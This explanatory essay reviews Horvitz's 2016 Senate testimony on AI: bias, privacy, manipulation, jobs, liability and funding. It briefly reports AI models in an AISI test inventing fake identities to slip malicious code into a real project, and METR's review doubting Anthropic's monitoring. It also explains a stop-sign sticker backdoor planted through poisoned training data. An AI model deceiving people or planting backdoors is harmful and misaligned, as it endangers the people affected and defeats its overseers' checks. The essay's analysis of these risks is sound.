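Horvitz wrote that the values guiding autonomous systems should be "aligned with the values of people and with greater society". His example was a self-driving car whose actions affect the relative risk of injury to its passengers and to pedestrians.

The method he had used for hospital patients shows the difficulty. Suppose (with invented numbers) that braking in a straight line carries a 5% chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian, while swerving carries a 3% chance of seriously injuring the passenger. If both injuries count equally, the car should swerve. If the manufacturer counts an injury to its customer twice as heavily, the weighted risk of swerving is 2 × 3 = 6, against 5 for braking, and the car should brake. The decision changes only because of the weight, which is an ethical judgment that an engineer has to enter as a number or leave the program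 to learn from examples.

Horvitz said researchers were studying how to represent, learn and specify such values. He did not say whose values should count when people disagree, as passengers and pedestrians might well do. Research can't settle who should choose the weight given to each value, although it can make those weights visible.

### Bias, and what EPIC asked for

Horvitz's main example of bias came from bail decisions, where some judges used predictions from statistical models to help choose whom to release before trial. He thought these decisions could improve people's lives and reduce costs, but he warned that the data could "encode and amplify" biases in how people had defined and collected it. He named no model, and his only footnote on the subject links to a conference website.

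A bail model learns from arrest records because nobody has a complete record of crimes. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two neighborhoods are released, and 100 in each group commit an offense. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, they may arrest 60 of the offenders there and 30 in the other. The model will estimate the risk at 6% in the first and 3% in the second, although the true risk is 10% in both. Testing the model against later arrest records will not reveal the error, because those records are skewed in the same way, and adding more of them will not correct it. If the authorities then send more police to the "riskier" neighborhood, the gap in the records will grow.

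Horvitz also mentioned that data can become less valid as it ages, and that people may apply models to populations unlike those in the training data. In response, he wanted research into how well models perform for different groups, which might lead to best practices for collecting and sharing datasets so that others could inspect them. He wrote that transparency "may be especially important in applications in governance".

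The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, sent the committee a less tentative letter for the hearing. The letter urged the committee to support "Algorithmic Transparency" as an essential way to make AI accountable, according to EPIC's *Congress to Examine Artificial Intelligence* (2016). EPIC was then involved in court cases about drone surveillance, car software, government risk scores for travelers, and secret source code in DNA forensics. The DNA forensics issue explains the demand well, because when a program's output helps convict someone, the defense has no good way to look for a mistake in it if the code is secret.

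Horvitz and EPIC both favored openness, but he treated it mainly as good professional practice, which a company or court could decline to follow, while EPIC wanted Congress to back it as public policy. EPIC's case was stronger where the state uses AI against a person, because a defendant can't choose another court. To expose the bias in the bail example, outsiders would need the training data and the outcomes for each group as well as the code. Horvitz's proposal to share datasets for inspection addressed this more specifically than EPIC's did.

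The dispute about bail continued. In a 2020 notice, EPIC wrote that research had found biases by race, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status in tools for assessing defendants before trial. That November, 56% of California's voters rejected a measure that would have replaced cash bail with mandatory use of these tools. The result does not show whether they objected to ending cash bail, requiring the tools, or both.

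### Manipulation and privacy

Horvitz gave manipulation only three sentences and no footnote. He wrote that people could combine machine learning, planning and optimization to build systems that influence what others believe and do, and could design them so that the targets do not notice.

A system for manipulating people could use the same pipeline from data to predictions to decisions that Horvitz recommended for hospitals. It would predict how each person will respond to each of many messages, send the most effective one, observe the result and improve its predictions. People would find this hard to detect because each of them sees only their own messages, which may look ordinary. The pattern is visible only to someone who can compare messages across many recipients, usually the company that sends or carries them. Horvitz called for work to "study, detect, and monitor" manipulation, but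 he did not say how outside researchers would get the necessary records.

Horvitz was concerned about privacy because programs can infer sensitive facts from data that seems harmless. A person's shopping may suggest a pregnancy or an illness that they have told nobody about. The remedies he listed were adding noise to data, releasing only summary statistics, encryption, and controls that let people trade some of their data for a more personalized service. He had coauthored a paper on such controls.

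For adding noise he cited a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of any published result. A survey with coin tosses illustrates the idea. Each person tosses a coin in secret. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If p is the true share of people for whom the answer is yes, then

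share who answer "yes" = 0.5 × p + 0.25

If 40% answer "yes", the overall rate, p, is about 30%. No single answer proves anything, because a person whose true answer is no still says "yes" a quarter of the time. This makes the estimate less accurate. Its typical error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 22 with 20.

This protects the people in a dataset, but it does much less about the inferences that worried Horvitz. A shop can learn from other customers' data, even with noise added, that certain purchases go with pregnancy, and then apply that pattern to a new customer's shopping basket. Preventing this requires restrictions on what the shop may infer or do with the result.

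### Machine learning attacks

In his section on cybersecurity, Horvitz returned to the second source of harm on his safety list. Every new use of AI gives attackers more places to interfere, and he expected both governments and private groups to try. He described a new threat, the machine learning attack, in which someone plants false or biased examples in a system's training data.

An attacker could add a few hundred photographs of stop signs to a dataset for self-driving cars, each showing a sign with a small yellow sticker and labeled "speed limit". A program trained on this data may learn to recognize ordinary stop signs correctly but misread any with the sticker. It would do well in the developer's tests, which contain no stickers, and the attacker could trigger the error later by putting one on a real sign. Unlike ordinary bugs, which turn up at random, this error occurs in a situation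 that the attacker chose and the tests leave out.

Horvitz suggested hardware and software security, encryption, new ways of monitoring a system's health, and failsafe design. Security and encryption can stop an intruder from altering a stored dataset, but they don't help if the developer collected the poisoned photographs from a public website, because the data was already false when it arrived. To catch such data, developers have to check where their examples came from and look for suspicious groups among them, neither of which he mentioned. Failsafe design could still limit the damage, for example if the car also uses a map of known stop signs and slows down whenever the camera's reading doesn't match the map.

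## How did Horvitz and the other witnesses answer the senators?

Cruz asked the panel how worried people should be about AI in general, and then, according to Route Fifty, rephrased the question as "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" Skynet is the military computer system in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity. According to the CRA, Cruz also asked whether Elon Musk was right to worry that AI developers were "summoning the demon", a phrase Musk had used in 2014. This question was awkward for Brockman because Cruz was asking him to judge his own boss. *Statement of Greg Brockman* names Musk as one of OpenAI's two chairmen.

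Reporters quoted only fragments of the answers and paraphrased the rest. In Route Fifty's account, Horvitz said there was a lot of hyperbole about AI, especially in Hollywood, and that current technology came nowhere near Skynet's abilities. The Register quoted him as saying that people needed to "reflect and review what's possible". But according to the CRA, he also thought it useful to imagine what could go badly wrong so as to prevent it, and he added, "The things we do today are really important."

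Moore called current systems "idiot savants" that could only "search the space we prescribe really well". In computer chess, for example, people choose the board, the legal moves and the goal, and the program then looks through possible games far better than any human can. It cannot decide to do something other than play chess. Brockman thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and considered it more important to work on questions that researchers could already answer.

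The CRA reported that the whole panel saw no imminent threat but thought it was time to start thinking about the danger. These views are compatible. Although AI was weak in 2016, when people should prepare for stronger systems depends on how long the preparation takes and how soon such systems might arrive.

Suppose general AI was equally likely to arrive in any year of Brockman's range, from 2026 to 2116, and that making it safe takes 20 years of research. If the research starts in 2016, it finishes in 2036, and the chance that general AI comes first is 10/90, or about 11%. If the research starts in 2026, it finishes in 2046, and the chance is 20/90, or about 22%. So even someone who thought general AI was probably many decades away had a reason to start early. Some early research would turn out to be useless, because nobody in 2016 knew how advanced systems would work. That is a reason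 to choose problems that don't depend on one design, such as side effects, but only a weak reason to wait.

Horvitz was also optimistic about the longer term. On the eve of the hearing, Gizmodo quoted him acknowledging concerns that "we lose control" of certain kinds of AI. In the full remark, which the BBC reported in January 2015, he also said that he did not think this would happen and that people would be "very proactive" in how they put AI to use. His optimism assumed that people would do the necessary work, so it should not reassure anyone who thinks they are doing it badly.

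### AI100

Horvitz and his wife, Mary, were already funding some of this work through AI100, which Stanford announced in December 2014. Their endowment is meant to support a century of studies, with a new panel of experts assessing AI and its effects every five years.

Two years before Cruz asked about Skynet, Horvitz wrote a memo on the project's scope that listed 18 topics for study, including the loss of control of AI systems. Other topics included privacy, law, economics, warfare, criminal uses of AI and the psychology of people who deal with smart machines. On loss of control, Horvitz asked whether the outcomes people feared were possible, how they might come about, and what research would make them less likely.

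Horvitz's written statement does not mention AI100, and press accounts of the hearing do not quote him on it. This is surprising, because AI100's first panel, chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, had answered Cruz's question almost directly that September. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

That finding adds only a little support to what the witnesses said. The panel studied life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so it had little reason to examine a danger that might come later. Horvitz also sat on the standing committee that oversees the studies, so although the panel wrote its own report, the report was not a fully independent check on his views.

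The later panels were more worried. In the second report, from 2021, the panel said that the field had reached a turning point and that people needed to pay attention to everyday uses of AI and to its abuse, according to Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils*. The third report came out in 2026. A summary in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes its subject as a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance", with examples from battlefield targeting to synthetic media. According to AI100, which Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto now chairs, each panel answers the same standing questions, so readers can compare the reports over time.

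### Low risk because of limited ability

Some evaluators still think the danger is low for much the same reason. In October 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had claimed that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

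The witnesses in 2016 and METR in 2026 both reasoned that a system cannot cause a catastrophe if it lacks the abilities to do so. This is a good argument when the premise is true, and nobody then needs to check the system's values. But it doesn't show how a system would behave if it had those abilities, and evaluators have to make the argument again for each more capable model.

The premise was also much easier to establish in 2016, when the gap between a chess program and Skynet was too wide to need measuring. By the summer of 2026, models in the AISI test were inventing fake identities to get malicious code into a real project. METR had to judge how far such abilities fell short of catastrophe, and it was not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk. Unlike the witnesses, who were answering on the spot, METR could examine a detailed case, including examples that Anthropic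 withheld from the public. Because of those examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Nelson's question about jobs

Senator Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, was more concerned about jobs. In *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs*, Riley quoted him as asking, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" He cited Musk's prediction that robots could take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living. Riley's main example was trucking, with 1.7 million American jobs at stake.

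Horvitz told the senators that the country "urgently" needed to prioritize "training and retraining". Riley placed this line in Horvitz's testimony, so it may have come from his prepared remarks rather than a reply to Nelson. *You know it's serious when Congress holds a hearing* (2017), a viewer's blog post, puts Nelson's comments on jobs at about 32 minutes into the video and the start of questions at about an hour.

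Nelson objected to retraining, saying that the country had just been through an election about lost jobs and that "maybe truck drivers don't want to be trained to work on a computer". The press accounts don't report an answer from Horvitz. Moore found it "interesting" that people worried about a lack of jobs when there was such a gap in AI training, but this reply offered little to a 55-year-old driver. He gave a better answer in his written statement, which said that workers would need to be able to work with advanced machines but would not need computer science degrees, and that AI itself could tailor training to each person and job.

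Retraining helps only if workers want it, the courses are good and jobs are available afterwards. The evidence on federal programs is discouraging. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reported an experiment that randomly assigned job seekers to different levels of help. One-to-one help from staff raised their earnings, but also offering them money for training did not raise earnings further over the next 30 months. Legislators who took Horvitz's advice would have needed to know which kinds of training work, and he gave no evidence on that.

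Trucking jobs have not collapsed so far. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.8 million in 2014 to 2.2 million in 2024. Trucks with nobody on board began regular commercial runs in Texas only in 2025, so the problem Nelson raised may still come.

### The job forecasts

In his written statement, Horvitz supported the case for training with several numbers from other organizations. One was an estimate that the number of computer and information analyst jobs would grow by almost 20% by 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 651,000 of these jobs in 2014 and 704,000 in 2024, a rise of about 8%. Jobs in information security more than doubled, while the larger group, systems analysts, shrank. The Bureau changed some job categories between those years, so the comparison is rough, but growth was probably well below the forecast.

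Another estimate, by the consulting firm Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, was that as many as 2 million manufacturing jobs could go unfilled over the following decade for lack of skilled people. This is hard to test because nobody counts the jobs that employers gave up on filling. Manufacturers had about a million openings at the peak in 2022, and far fewer by 2025. In 2024 the same two organizations forecast that up to 1.9 million jobs could go unfilled by 2033. The predicted shortage was still about 2 million jobs and still about ten years away, which makes it weak grounds for policy.

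Horvitz also wrote that the country had over 5 million unfilled positions and that new technologies had created many of them. But American employers were then hiring about that many people every month. Even if everyone had the right skills, there would still be millions of openings at any moment because people change jobs.

His last forecast came from the consulting firm McKinsey, which estimated that advanced digital capabilities could add $2.2 trillion to American GDP by 2025. The estimate covered digital technology in general and compared the economy with one that used less of that technology. Nobody can observe that other economy, so the estimate can't be checked against the GDP figures for 2025.

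More recent evidence raises doubts about who needs help. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to people employers never hired, and suggested AI only as a possible cause. Their estimate assumes that the pre-pandemic trend would have continued.

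Even so, this pattern differs from the one Nelson and Horvitz discussed. Nelson pictured a driver losing his job to a machine, and Horvitz wrote that people without the right technical skills faced an uncertain future. If AI is part of the cause, it has also hurt some graduates who acquired office skills but could not find a first job. A retraining program for laid-off workers would not cover them.

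Horvitz's request for "reflection, planning, and monitoring" seems to have held up better than the figures he cited from others. He wanted researchers to study which jobs were growing or shrinking and where. Stanford HAI reported in October 2026 that its Digital Economy Lab had built dashboards to measure how AI was changing employment.

### Liability, opaque systems and bias

Horvitz discussed liability at the hearing, though his written statement does not mention it. The Register described the question as whether to blame the programmer, the user or the software when an intelligent computer makes a mistake. "Who is responsible for what? Things are unsettled in this space," Horvitz said. Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) gave the example of a self-driving car crash in which carmakers, insurers and the public might be unable to agree on who was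 at fault.

When a human driver carelessly causes a crash, the injured person can claim against the driver, and an insurer usually pays. When a self-driving car causes a crash, its passenger may not have been careless. The injured person can then claim that the car was defective, but that is hard to prove if the car's behavior came from millions of learned numbers and no engineer wrote a faulty line of code.

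Horvitz was right that this was unsettled. Courts have since dealt with it case by case under existing law, which can be slow. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla one third of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system, and the driver two thirds.

The problem of proof is part of the wider problem of understanding how AI systems make decisions. The Register reported that witnesses described the decision-making of current systems as "opaque to human beings". The heart failure model Horvitz helped build was fairly easy to inspect, because it attached a weight to each of 253 facts about the patient and a doctor could read the list. In a large neural network, a single weight usually means nothing to a person.

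According to the CRA, Horvitz said that users would need to understand why a system makes a recommendation in order to trust it. This was one of his main themes, along with building systems that complement human abilities. An explanation is useful when someone can check it. If a program lists three recent admissions as the reason a patient is at high risk, the doctor can look at the records. But a program can also produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and people may then trust it more than they should.

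He also told the senators that AI made cybersecurity harder because developers often assemble systems from separate modules. For example, a hospital might use one company's speech recognition to take notes and another company's program to suggest treatments from them. An attacker who can make the first program transcribe a dose incorrectly can influence the second program's suggestions without tampering with it directly.

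On bias, he said, "You don't want high-stakes applications to have cultural biases." The Register illustrated the risk with a paper by Chinese researchers who claimed that a program could identify criminals from photographs of their faces. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington later argued that the program had probably learned to detect smiles. The pictures of criminals were official identity photographs, while the others came from the internet, where people tend to choose flattering ones. Outsiders could find the flaw because the researchers had published their method.

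### What the other witnesses wanted

The witnesses had different priorities, but reporters recorded no dispute among them. They agreed that the government should spend more on AI research and that the country had too few trained people. All four worked for institutions that stood to gain from public research money or from the graduates it would help train, so their agreement is weaker evidence for these views than it seems.

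Moore cared most about what he called the "talent war". He wrote that, in his experience, a computer science graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line. He gave no data for this, but it would explain why companies were offering academics packages of $2 million to $3 million to leave, as The Register reported. Professors who left would also stop training students. Moore therefore suggested multi-year "star grants" to keep the top 100 researchers in universities, along with more fellowships and better mathematics and computing in schools. The grants could work quickly, but teaching more children would take longer, since a 12-year-old in 2016 would be only 22 in 2026.

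Brockman wanted companies to compete on products but share basic research. His example was DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, which had published the methods it used to play Atari games but not the details of how it applied them to save energy in Google's data centers. He wrote that publishing helped laboratories make faster progress and attract scientists. OpenAI later moved away from this policy. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety.

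The witnesses' answers showed some tension between openness and safety. According to The Hill's *Lawmakers mull US role in AI technology* (2016), Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked about immediate policy concerns. Moore warned that AI was "available to bad guys too" and that repressive regimes could use face recognition. Brockman replied that openness was the biggest thing to watch. Publishing research helps repressive regimes as well as universities, but the press accounts do not mention anyone asking the two men how to weigh openness against safety.

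Brockman also made the most specific case for public funding. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and Engadget reported him as saying that industry spent $8 billion. He cited evidence that society would benefit most if spending on basic research were two to four times its actual level. The reasoning is that companies do too little basic research because a company pays the full cost of a discovery but gets only part of the benefit, since others can use it too. The estimate was for basic research in general, and AI might be an exception, since Brockman wrote that an advance in AI could lead to new products within months, usually from whoever had made the advance.

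He also asked for better ways to measure AI, so that the government could distinguish progress from hype. He pointed to the driverless car races run by the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 the best car covered seven miles of a 150-mile desert course, and three years later six of eleven teams completed a course in a mock city. He wrote that general systems would need new tests because they would be able to do many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble. METR and AISI now do some of this testing. Of the panel's requests, this one did most to address Cruz's question about Skynet, because a government that measures what AI can do is less likely to be surprised by it.

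Chien told the senators that exploring "the nooks and crannies of the Solar System" would require AI. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover that waited for instructions at each step would get little done. NASA's rovers already used AI to navigate, and an AI-controlled spacecraft had been observing events on Earth for a dozen years. Chien said there was "no clear financial motive" for exploring the solar system. This makes the case for public funding stronger than most of the others at the hearing, because companies had good reasons to pay for speech recognition and self-driving cars themselves.
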